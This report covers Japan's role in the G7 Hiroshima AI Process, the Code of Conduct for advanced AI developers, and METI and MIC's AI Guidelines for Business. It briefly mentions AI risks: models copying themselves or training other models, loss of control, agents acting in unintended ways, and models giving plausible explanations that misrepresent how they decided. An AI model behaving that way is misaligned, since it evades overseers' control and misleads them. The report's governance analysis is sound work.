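# METI and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: Japan's part in international rules for advanced AI

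## What is the Hiroshima AI Process, and what does it ask of AI developers?

The Hiroshima AI Process is the work on governing advanced AI that the Group of Seven (G7) launched in May 2023, when Japan held the group's yearly presidency. The G7 is an informal forum of seven large democratic economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no legislature or court, and each member decides whether to act at home on the group's joint statements. The process therefore produced voluntary principles and a voluntary code of conduct, rather than a treaty, for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

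The group's ministers began discussing AI principles in 2016, and those talks helped prepare the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. The new development in 2023 was the spread of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. The South China Morning Post reported in its coverage of that spring's ministerial meeting that the chatbot ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in less than three months.

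Five Japanese bodies appear in the story:

- The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for industrial and trade policy.
- The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees telecommunications, and one of its officials, Yoichi Iida, chaired the G7 working group on the process, according to the title page of Iida's *Japan’s Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024).
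- The Digital Agency modernises the government's own digital services, and its minister led parallel G7 talks on cross-border data flows.
- The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across ministries and ran the Japanese public consultation on the draft principles.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts Japan's diplomacy, which includes the Friends Group, the countries that support the aims of the process and that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *Economic Diplomacy*.

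### From April to December 2023

The heads of the Digital Agency, MIC and METI co-chaired a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers called for the G7 to take stock of generative AI soon and planned further talks on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They also endorsed an action plan on interoperability, meaning that countries' rules and tools can work alongside one another. Under the plan, the G7 would involve more companies and experts in writing international technical standards and hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. The declaration did not yet mention a code for developers.

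Three weeks later the leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they instructed ministers to set up the process through a working group and hold its discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that runs practical AI projects, were to help. The list of topics was almost the same as in April.

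MIC hosted the next ministers' meeting, by video on 7 September, to review the working group's interim results, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). In their statement, the ministers set out ten draft principles and promised a code of conduct for developers (G7, 2023). Negotiators changed the draft over the following weeks. The draft called for safety measures before deployment, while the final version covers the whole life of a system. The final version also added an eleventh principle on training data, personal data and intellectual property, matters the ministers had said in September they were still considering. It softened the wording on technical standards from "alignment with" recognised standards to adoption "where appropriate".

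Japan's Cabinet Office consulted on the draft principles from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The G7 leaders published the finished version before the consultation closed. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, they welcomed the 11 principles and the Code of Conduct, called on developers to commit to the Code, and told ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year. Comments from the last week of the consultation could therefore influence the December texts at most.

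The ministers agreed on that framework on 1 December. MIC, the Digital Agency and METI hosted the meeting, and MIC's minister, Suzuki Junji, chaired the part on AI, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023).

### The framework, the principles and the Code

The Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the G7 (2023) ministers attached to their December statement, has four parts:

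1. An OECD report on generative AI, which identifies the risks and opportunities that G7 members considered most important. Among the risks are disinformation, loss of privacy and infringement of intellectual property.
2. The Guiding Principles, in two versions.
3. The Code of Conduct.
4. Project-based cooperation, such as an international competition for ways to promote trust and counter disinformation.

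The second and third parts are easy to confuse because the same 11 sentences appear in both. The Guiding Principles for developers are the 11 principles of 30 October, and they concern "advanced AI systems". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* explains this term only as the most advanced AI systems, including the leading foundation models (large models on which others build many different applications) and generative AI. The Guiding Principles for all AI actors, added in December, extend the 11 principles to everyone who develops, provides or uses such systems, as far as each principle is relevant to their role. They also add a twelfth, which says that AI actors should improve their own and others' digital literacy and share information about new risks.

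The Code of Conduct is for developers alone. It has no twelfth action, but under the shared 11 headings it generally goes into more detail than the principles do. Principle 6, for example, calls for robust security controls and briefly suggests securing model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training), algorithms, servers and datasets. Action 6 repeats this and adds that developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access, review their security measures regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. In compact form, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to:

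1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and help outsiders to report them, for instance by paying bounties;
3. publish a transparency report for each significant new release, with its capabilities, limitations and test results;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
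5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, and train staff in them;
6. secure weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against intruders and insiders;
7. provide watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated content, where technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on safety, security and societal risks;
9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education;
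10. contribute to international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The strength of the wording varies. Developers "commit" to pay attention to dangerous capabilities and "should" publish transparency reports, but the G7 only "encourages" them to put safeguards in place for copyrighted content. These differences have no legal effect because the text is voluntary, but they give some idea of where the members agreed most firmly.

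### Action 1 in practice

Most of the Code's safety content is in Action 1. A company following it would have its own staff and independent outsiders test a new language model using several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm. The company would run these tests in a secure environment at several points in the model's life, above all before release, and fix or reduce the problems found. It would also keep its technical documentation up to date and record its datasets, processes and decisions so that someone could later trace a fault to its origin.

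The Code names seven kinds of risk for these tests. One is that a system lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. Another is that a model may find or exploit software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks, although the Code adds that the same ability can be used for defence and may belong in a product for that reason. Developers should also examine risks to health and safety when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure, and the risk that models copy themselves or train other models.

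The remaining three are broader. One is societal risk, which includes harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law. Another is threats to democratic values and human rights, including the spread of disinformation. The last is the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

This list is fairly specific for a text that seven governments and the EU had to approve within months. A safety team could draw up a test plan from it, but the Code doesn't explain how to judge the results. It says that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and its preamble describes systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights as unacceptable, but it sets no threshold for either. If outside testers found that a model helps a novice through one difficult step in making a pathogen, but not through the others, one company might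 delay the release, a second might add a filter, and a third might decide that the remaining steps are protection enough. All three could maintain that they had followed Action 1.

The Code leaves test methods just as open. It contains no standard test for any of the seven risks, no minimum number of checkpoints and no rule on who counts as an independent tester. Developers are to consider the risks "as appropriate", and they decide what is appropriate. There is no penalty for a company that endorses the Code and then ignores it, and no supervisor who could establish that it had done so. The G7 members promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools, which later led to the OECD's reporting framework.

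### How different regimes could share one text

In 2023 the G7 members disagreed on whether AI needed its own legislation. Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar at Kyoto University, described the division in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Canada and the EU, including France, Germany and Italy, favoured comprehensive binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. All members wanted "risk-based" policy, but the term had different meanings. In the EU's AI Act it meant sorting systems into four legal categories by purpose and user, while in the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) it meant estimating the likelihood and size of harm for each system.

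The G7 members agreed on conduct and left the choice of legal instrument to each government. The April declaration, the May communiqué and the ministers' statement of December all state, in nearly the same sentence, that policy instruments may vary across the G7. The September statement specified that a jurisdiction could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or a combination. The EU could thus treat the Code as a companion to its coming legislation, and the United States could treat it as an extension of what it already had. The American developer Inflection AI made the second point on the day the Code was published. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* supported the Code because the Code built on the commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July and extended them beyond the United States.

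Vague wording also helped. In a February 2024 article, the Government of Japan explained that the texts were somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on them. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, considered it a great achievement to have included as much detail as they did, and stressed that the whole framework had taken seven months. Matsuo advises the government, so his praise is not disinterested, but the process was fast compared with legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it was not published in the EU's Official Journal until July 2024.

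### Criticism of the Code, and the case for keeping it flexible

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) want the Code to succeed, and they offer the most detailed critique of it. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, they compared the Code with the rules and policies of the G7 members and found a large overlap, but they argue that it is not specific enough to be of much practical use. Its scope is unclear, for example, because it has no criteria for deciding which systems count as advanced. A regulator could look at the computation used in training, the size and quality of the dataset, or the kinds of input and output a model handles, and each test would cover a different group of developers.

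Their proposals fall roughly into two groups. The first would make the existing actions easier to apply. The G7 would add a glossary, a fuller list of typical risks (such as fabricated answers and job losses from automation) and categories of systems by potential harm. It would also provide standard formats for transparency and incident reports, so that readers could compare companies.

Other proposals would add duties that the Code does not contain. High-risk advanced systems would need certification, and auditors would check them repeatedly over their lifetime. People harmed by such systems would have access to quick and cheap dispute resolution, and G7 members would discuss whether to shift the burden of proof in victims' favour. Governments would accept limits on their own use of AI, including requirements for a legal basis, a legitimate aim and independent oversight. Another proposal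 is to consider extending the Code to companies that deploy AI and to users. Only the Guiding Principles for all AI actors now cover these two groups.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa nonetheless defend the Code's voluntary form. The Code is soft law, guidance meant to shape conduct without legal penalties, and they argue that soft law can still have practical force. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation. The parties to a contract may refer to it, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Legislators can also borrow from it, which would bring national rules closer together without a treaty. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this could happen through the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with general literature on soft law, not with a contract or judgment in which the Code made a difference.

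Some critics think even a better voluntary text would not be enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that belongs to a partners' network of the Friends Group, welcomed the process in June 2025 as critical progress. In the same statement, which appears in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP argued that voluntary commitments cannot provide the legal clarity that human rights need, and it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

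All these reformers face the difficulty that the G7 could agree on the Code partly because it left gaps. A glossary or a common report template would require no government to change its law, and the G7 could probably add either with little opposition. Risk categories modelled on the AI Act, or a new burden of proof, would be harder to add. They would write one member's legal choices into a text that the others could accept because it left such choices to them.

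## What did METI do, and what did other parts of the Japanese government do?

MIC and the Foreign Ministry did most of the recorded work on the Hiroshima texts. METI co-hosted the G7 ministers' meetings of April and December 2023, but its minister spoke mainly about guidance for Japanese businesses and developing the country's AI industry. The Cabinet Office coordinated the ministries, and the Digital Agency focused on cross-border data flows.

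### Who did the work in 2023

An MIC official, Yoichi Iida, chaired the G7 working group. The best evidence on the other ministries comes from the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts that the Cabinet Office set up in May 2023 with Matsuo Yutaka as chair. The council met on 7 November, eight days after the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record that Takaichi Sanae, then the science minister and now prime minister, opened the meeting by crediting the Guiding Principles for developers and the Code to several ministries, above all MIC and the Foreign Ministry. Her only comment on the Cabinet Office's role was that it would continue to support the work. Officials from MIC and the Foreign Ministry then reported to the council on the process.

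Ishii Taku, a parliamentary vice-minister (a junior political post), attended for METI. The ministers of METI and MIC were both absent and sent written statements. MIC's minister, Suzuki Junji, wrote about presenting the Hiroshima AI Process alongside the prime minister at a United Nations forum in Kyoto in October, and about the plan to extend the principles to all AI actors by the end of the year. METI's minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, began with computing power, foundation models and training for workers. He mentioned the process once, in a list with the American executive order on AI and the British AI Safety Summit, as one of the international debates to which Japan would contribute. The rule-making he described as METI's own was the domestic guidance, which METI was preparing with MIC and a network of more than 100 experts.

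METI was also active abroad on a separate matter, trying to bring the scarce processors used for AI into Japan. One council member thanked it for this "GPU diplomacy", a play on "vaccine diplomacy".

At the ministers' meeting on 1 December, Suzuki led the discussion of AI and the digital minister, Kono Taro, chaired the one on data flows, according to METI's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023). Nishimura chaired neither. In his statement, he said that AI policy had to balance innovation with discipline and offered the coming business guidelines as a tool for this. He also wanted different countries' AI rules, including those of the United States, to work together so that companies could easily operate across borders. The G7 had been pursuing this interoperability since April.

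A METI official later credited MIC in public. Suga Chizuru directed METI's Digital Economy Division, one of the two offices METI lists as responsible for the December meeting. In an April 2024 roundtable published in the magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF), she said that Prime Minister Kishida had proposed the process as his own initiative, and that earlier contributions by MIC "and others" to global discussions on AI had helped Japan win the trust it needed to chair sensitive talks. Officials rarely play down their own ministry's achievements, so her remark is good evidence that METI did not lead the negotiations.

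Neither the council's minutes nor METI's account of the December meeting identifies the ministry that drafted the Guiding Principles or the Code, and Takaichi praised the work as a whole. METI staff may have commented on drafts or supplied passages, but these documents do not show whether they did.

Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for CSIS, traces the division of work between MIC and METI to the mid-2010s, before the Hiroshima Process began. MIC published draft principles for AI research in April 2016 and draft guidelines for international discussion in July 2017, while Japan was helping to prepare the OECD's AI Principles. After the OECD adopted those in 2019, the debate turned to putting principles into practice, and METI took the lead within Japan with a report in 2021 and guidelines for companies in 2022. As a result, when the G7 took up generative AI,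 MIC had the international experience and METI had closer links with business.

Ichikawa writes that only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI technology, and that the Cabinet Office depends on staff on short transfers, mostly from those two ministries. An official who worked on the process for the Cabinet Office could therefore have been on loan from METI.

### The Cabinet Office and the AI Strategy Council

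The Cabinet Office used the council to gather advice and coordinate the ministries' projects. Those present on 7 November included Matsuo, three other academics, a lawyer, and the heads of a creative agency and a cloud-computing company. Murai Hideki, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the government's AI strategy team, told them that the government had started from the summary of issues they wrote in May, and that they had also discussed the government's approach to the Hiroshima AI Process.

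Judging by the minutes, the council advised and received reports, while the ministries dealt with other governments. That is a smaller role than JEF credited it with when introducing Matsuo as chairman of the body that "compiled" the process. The council influenced domestic policy more directly. According to Ichikawa, it instructed MIC and METI in June 2023 to merge their separate AI guidelines.

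The members' comments, which the minutes record without names, were more critical than the ministers' speeches. One member said the principles contained almost nothing about disinformation. The December framework included a project on the subject, but the G7 had been discussing disinformation since April, so the comment may not have been the reason. Another member pointed out that the Hiroshima AI Process dealt with highly advanced, high-risk systems while MIC and METI were writing domestic guidance for AI in general, and asked the government to reconcile the two.

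A third comment concerned compliance. The Cabinet Office had proposed studying how to make sure that companies follow the guidelines and similar codes, and the options included outside audits and certification. The member supported some form of checking but recalled recent incidents at companies holding Japan's Privacy Mark, a certificate for the handling of personal data. Audits can test for bias or fairness only to a limited extent, and their results may go out of date as a system continues to learn. A certificate could therefore mislead people into thinking that a whole model was safe.

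Coordination has since moved up to the AI Strategic Headquarters, which Japan's AI Act of 2025 created. The prime minister heads it, and every minister is a member.

### METI at later G7 ministers' meetings

METI has continued to send a politician to the G7's technology meetings, always alongside colleagues from MIC and the Digital Agency. Ishii went to Verona and Trento in March 2024, when Italy held the presidency. In the session on AI governance, he presented the new Japan AI Safety Institute and called for joint work on methods of assessing AI safety, according to METI (2024). The ministers also agreed to develop tools for monitoring how the Code of Conduct was being applied. Of everything in METI's reports on the three later meetings, this agreement is the closest to the core of the process, but it was a collective decision and the reports give no sign that METI proposed it.

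The next two delegations concentrated on industry. In Montreal in December 2025, State Minister Ino Toshiro spoke mainly about supply chains, overcapacity and quantum technology (METI, *State Minister Ino Participates in the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministers’*, 2025). He also said that AI was beginning to affect people's behaviour strongly and that the G7 should keep discussing how to respond.

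Parliamentary Vice-Minister Komori Takuo represented METI at a meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. He argued for opening up AI models so that developers could build new services faster, and described METI's help for small companies that adopt AI, according to METI's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Komori Visits the French Republic* (2026). He also promoted a Japanese plan to place data centres where low-carbon power is available. He discussed safety separately with Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and they agreed to keep working closely on cybersecurity related to high-performance AI.

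### The Friends Group and other outreach

MIC and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) have promoted the texts outside the G7, mainly through the Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Membership is voluntary, according to MOFA's overview *AI Diplomacy*, and doesn't show that a government has put the principles into effect.

The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* lists the Japanese speakers: Prime Minister Ishiba and the digital minister by video, a state minister from MIC, the science minister, and a parliamentary vice-minister from the Foreign Ministry, who closed the meeting. It lists no speaker from METI. Members presented their AI policies and visited the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. The group met in Tokyo again in March 2026, and a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign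 affairs again attended the closing ceremony.

The 2025 meeting also launched the Partners' Community, through which companies and other organisations support the group's work. It began with 16 members. Seven were Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, and five were American: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other four were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA and the non-profit SaferAI. The partners are to help member governments apply the texts and to persuade more companies to join the OECD's reporting framework. This gives the process a way to reach companies in countries that had no part in writing the Code.

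MIC pays for much of this. Its budget plan, *国内外におけるAIガバナンスの実現*, sets aside ¥300 million for a programme that covers the Friends Group's meetings and a GPAI centre in Tokyo whose projects help put the Hiroshima texts into practice. The programme also covers internet governance and data flows, so only part of the money goes to the Hiroshima process. A further ¥130 million goes to the OECD. Both sums are the same as in fiscal 2025.

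The Foreign Ministry approached the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, through its diplomatic network. On 18 March 2025 Japan's mission in Geneva exchanged documents with the Forum for a project to promote the Code among AI companies in Southeast Asia, India, Africa and elsewhere. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Geneva's *Exchange of Documents with the World Economic Forum (WEF)* (2025) gives the Forum's knowledge of AI and its contacts with private companies as the reasons for choosing it. It sets no target for how many companies should adopt the Code, so there is no obvious way to judge the project's success.

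### Japan's summit diplomacy in 2026

On 17 June 2026, Takaichi represented Japan at a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France, with the heads of 12 AI and software companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Japan's Sakana AI. According to MOFA's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she presented the Hiroshima AI Process as proof that Japan had led the international discussion on trustworthy AI. She warned of serious risks from frontier AI (the most capable models) and asked for attention to the cybersecurity of banks, telecommunications and power supply. She promised investment in AI for particular industries and for robots, and spoke of hosting an AI summit in Japan.

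Such a summit would join a series that began at Bletchley in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Japan has taken part in all four but hosted none. At a meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters on 10 July, Takaichi told Onoda Kimi, the minister in charge of AI strategy, to make arrangements with other countries quickly so that Japan could host one soon, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *人工知能戦略本部*. She gave METI's minister, Akazawa Ryosei, the task of developing "physical AI", the use of AI in robots and other machines. Much as in 2023, METI had the industrial task while another minister handled the diplomacy.

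Japan has strengthened its ties with France, the G7 president for 2026. In April, the two governments issued a joint statement on AI safety, the use of AI for security and help for third countries. Telecompaper's *Japan and France discuss 5G, 6G and AI security* reports that MIC discussed AI security and other subjects with the French economy ministry on 5 November.

Four days later, President Macron hosted a meeting on the safety and security of advanced AI. Takaichi joined online and said that cyberattacks and loss of control were new dangers that countries could only address together, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026). She repeated that Japan wanted to host a summit soon.

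Japan very probably signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call, although accounts differ. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that it had not. That report was probably based on an early list of six countries that did not include Japan. The list appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), with a note that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government published a list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. This later official list is the better evidence, but some doubt remains because it also omits Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes among the companies.

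In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories list the Hiroshima AI Process first among the efforts they are building on. They go further than the Code in some respects. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model within their control, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. But the Paris Call shares a weakness with the Code in that it sets no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

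### From safety rules to adoption

The G7's ministers have changed their agenda since 2023, as the AI items at four of their meetings show.

| Meeting | AI topics | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, online | Governance of advanced AI | Comprehensive Policy Framework |
| March 2024, Verona and Trento | Industrial use, AI in the public sector, follow-up to the Hiroshima AI Process | Plans to spread the Hiroshima texts and monitor the Code |
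| December 2025, Montreal | Industrial use and research | Support for an AI adoption roadmap; a blueprint for small and medium-sized companies |
| May 2026, Paris | Secure AI, adoption, openness | A shared vocabulary for open AI; a tool with which small companies can assess their readiness; support for frameworks such as the Hiroshima AI Process |

The change was greatest in Montreal. The Hiroshima AI Process does not appear in METI's summary of that declaration, and the only trace of the concerns of 2023 is a brief reference to "ensuring reliability". METI probably emphasises the industrial topics it cares about in its summaries, but the ministers' two main AI documents that month were both about getting more companies to use AI.

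The comparison exaggerates the shift a little, because the ministers met in December 2023 specifically to finish the framework. They had never treated safety as their only goal, and Nishimura spent part of that meeting on strengthening Japan's AI development. Safety also became somewhat more prominent again in 2026, mostly as security. The Paris ministers put secure AI first among their four themes and referred to design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse. The title of the Evian lunch, "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption", presents safety as a condition for using AI widely.

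On balance, the G7 has moved from writing rules for developers to helping businesses adopt AI, and it now discusses risk largely as part of that second aim. None of the results METI reports from the 2025 and 2026 meetings adds to the Code's guidance for developers. The newer commitments are in the Paris Call, which France arranged outside the G7's formal meetings. Its commitments for developers go further than the Hiroshima texts, but only four of the seven G7 members are on the Dutch list of signatories. Germany, Italy and the United States are missing, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

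## How do the AI Guidelines for Business bring the Hiroshima texts to Japanese companies?

The AI Guidelines for Business are non-binding guidance from METI and MIC for every organisation in Japan that develops, provides or uses AI, including public bodies. They reproduce the Hiroshima texts in Japanese and specify which texts each kind of company should read. The G7 material fills only part of the document. The rest covers all kinds of AI, from travel-booking agents to mobile robots, and draws heavily on METI's earlier work on company governance.

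### How three documents became one

By 2023 Japanese companies had three official documents on AI to consult: MIC's draft guidelines for developers (2017), MIC's guidelines on using AI (2019) and METI's governance guidelines (2022). In a May 2023 paper, the AI Strategy Council supported wider use of AI but called for "guardrails" against its risks, as the METI official Iino (2024) recounts in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*. The council then told the two ministries to merge their documents.

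METI and MIC ran the project as a joint secretariat, and each consulted its own panel of experts. They published a draft in December 2023, the same month as the Comprehensive Policy Framework, and took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. On 19 April they presented version 1.0 to the council and released it, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

The two ministries still share the work. Slides that MIC's secretariat prepared in March 2026 show that each ministry has a responsible office and an expert panel, and that both use the consultancy PwC as a contractor. The ministries call the Guidelines a "living document" and released revised versions on 28 March 2025 (version 1.1) and 31 March 2026 (version 1.2).

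### METI's part: agile governance

MIC's two older documents explained principles for developing and using AI. METI's document listed management steps a company could take to put such principles into practice, and illustrated them with imaginary examples. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) shows that the ministries used METI's document as the basis for Part 2E of the new Guidelines, on governance. They also based the detailed advice in the annex on it. METI's authorship is therefore much easier to establish here than in the Hiroshima texts.

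The central idea is agile governance. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), MIC and METI advise companies to repeat a cycle of risk analysis, goal setting, system design, operation and evaluation. They argue that writing a fixed procedure and checking that staff follow it works badly where software and the physical world are closely connected, because such systems are complex and even the goals of governance keep changing.

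Suppose a retail chain wants to buy a service that ranks job applications. If it follows the Guidelines, it first weighs the benefits and risks. The service would save recruiters time, but a model trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the prejudices in them, and deleting each applicant's sex from the data may not help if other details reveal it. The chain also considers how applicants would react and how much experience its staff have with AI. It then decides whether to use the service. If it goes ahead, it sets a goal that fits its wider business aims, such as having a recruiter read every application before the chain rejects anyone.

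The chain then designs a management system to reach that goal. It puts a named manager in charge and agrees with the supplier on who keeps which records. It also trains recruiters to have their own reasons before accepting a ranking, because people tend to trust automated advice too readily. Once the service is running, the chain tells applicants that it uses AI, explains results to those who ask and gives a contact for complaints.

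Evaluation might show that the rankings put older applicants at a disadvantage. This finding would pass along the chain to the supplier, which could ask the model's developer to re-examine the model. If a new law were passed, the companies in the chain would return to the risk analysis and might set a different goal.

The first step is hard because many companies do not know where AI is used around them. The AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry body, approached 115 companies in 2025 and received 47 valid answers. About 90% could not tell whether their suppliers and other business partners used AI. Sakuma, who represents the association on a government panel, reported this in March 2026, according to MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). The companies that had done the most about governance were also the most aware of these gaps. Sakuma concluded that a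 complete inventory of AI uses was unrealistic and that companies should first find the uses that could do serious damage.

The annex also describes what companies do in practice. Slides from MIC and METI explain that, for version 1.2, the ministries updated the accounts of NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT DATA and added accounts of IBM and Amazon Web Services. The IBM account describes the board that oversees the company's use of technology, and the Amazon Web Services account covers its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. All seven are large technology businesses, so a small manufacturer may find few practices it can copy.

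Panel members also worried about the Guidelines' growing length. METI has drafted a shorter guide for organisations new to AI governance, and MIC has prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passages.

### Where the Hiroshima texts appear

The main text of the Guidelines explains aims and principles, and the annex explains how to carry them out. Part 2 applies to every business. Its section C contains ten general guidelines for any AI, covering safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and other matters. Section D adds the G7's Guiding Principles for all AI actors. The Code of Conduct appears in Part 3, which is for developers, and again in the annex for developers.

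Parts 3, 4 and 5 each deal with one role:

- **Developers** build and train models, and adjust them after release. The ministries ask them to handle training data lawfully, check for bias, build in security and keep records that outsiders could verify. Developers should also tell providers about a system's limits and foreseeable risks. The Code is an additional text for those who develop advanced AI systems.
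- **Providers** build AI into products or services for others. They should stay within the uses that the developer intended and check whether the customer's conditions differ from those the developer assumed. They should also watch for bias, share information about faults and incidents, and publish terms of service and a privacy policy.
- **Business users** apply AI in their own work. They should follow the provider's instructions, keep personal and confidential data out of systems where it does not belong, and consider how accurate an output is before relying on it. When AI helps them to assess people, they should inform those people and be ready to explain the result.

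The Guidelines do not cover consumers or those who only supply data. A company may have several roles. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント*, Minoda (2026) gives the example of a firm that is both a developer and a provider because it fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and offers the resulting system to customers.

Few Japanese companies are likely to build advanced models, so the Code will affect most of them indirectly, through the information that passes from developer to provider to user. In the hiring example, the retail chain has no reason to run the Code's tests. It depends on the developer to find the model's weaknesses and on the supplier to pass on the warning.

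### What changed in version 1.2

In March 2026 the ministries rewrote the passages that connect the Guidelines to the Hiroshima texts. They widened the audience for the Guiding Principles and softened the wording on the Code.

| Subject | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 1.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience of Part 2D | Businesses involved with advanced AI systems | Businesses involved with any AI system |
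| Wording of Part 2D | They "should comply with" the listed principles | They "should act in line with" the Guiding Principles for all AI actors |
| Wording on the Code, for developers of advanced AI | They "should comply with" it | It is "desirable" that they refer to it |

The marked-up edition of version 1.2 shows these changes, and the clean documents agree with it. The contents page of MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025) limits Part 2D to businesses involved with advanced AI. The annex heading listed in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) still refers to matters that developers of advanced AI should comply with. In the clean overview of version 1.2, MIC and METI address Part 2D to businesses involved with all AI systems and simply refer developers of advanced AI to the Code.

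MIC and METI hardly explained the revision. Their slides on the update describe it only as a partial change to the documents referred to, and the minutes of the 12 March expert meeting that discussed the new version record no debate about it. The ministries may have wanted to tidy the text. Version 1.1 relied largely on their own summaries of the G7 texts, whereas version 1.2 prints the G7's wording and matches each text to the audience in its title. Another possible reason is that "comply" did not suit a voluntary code.

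The wider audience for Part 2D creates little new work for companies that use only simple AI. A shop that forecasts sales with a simple program now falls under Part 2D, but the principles are still about advanced AI systems and apply only as far as they suit a company's role.

The softer wording could matter more to the few companies that build advanced models. Part 2D still contains the 11 principles, so the ministries still expect these developers to identify and reduce risks, but they have softened the detail that the Code adds. A developer that never examined whether its model could copy itself would have departed from version 1.1, whereas under version 1.2 it has only neglected a text that the ministries recommend consulting. That recommendation is weaker than the commitment the G7 leaders asked for in 2023. However, the ministries have not abandoned the Code, since version 1.2 also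 encourages developers who follow it to join the OECD's reporting framework.

Most of the other new material concerns physical AI and AI agents, which pursue a goal with some independence. The ministries warn that such systems may act in unintended ways and give attackers more ways in. They advise companies to give agents only the permissions and data they need, to have people approve consequential actions, and to review records of what agents have done. They also caution developers not to take a language model's explanation of its own decision at face value, because the model produces a plausible reason without showing how it reached the decision.

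### The AI Promotion Act and its guideline

Between versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the guidelines, Japan passed the AI Promotion Act, formally the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies. It came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 in effect places a duty on companies, according to an August 2026 newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

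Article 7 obliges businesses that use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, though lawyers can disagree about how much this requires. The government told parliament that it was a duty to make an effort. But Hirano Susumu, a law professor who chairs one of MIC's panels, pointed out at the March meeting that businesses "must cooperate", whereas citizens and research institutions need only try to.

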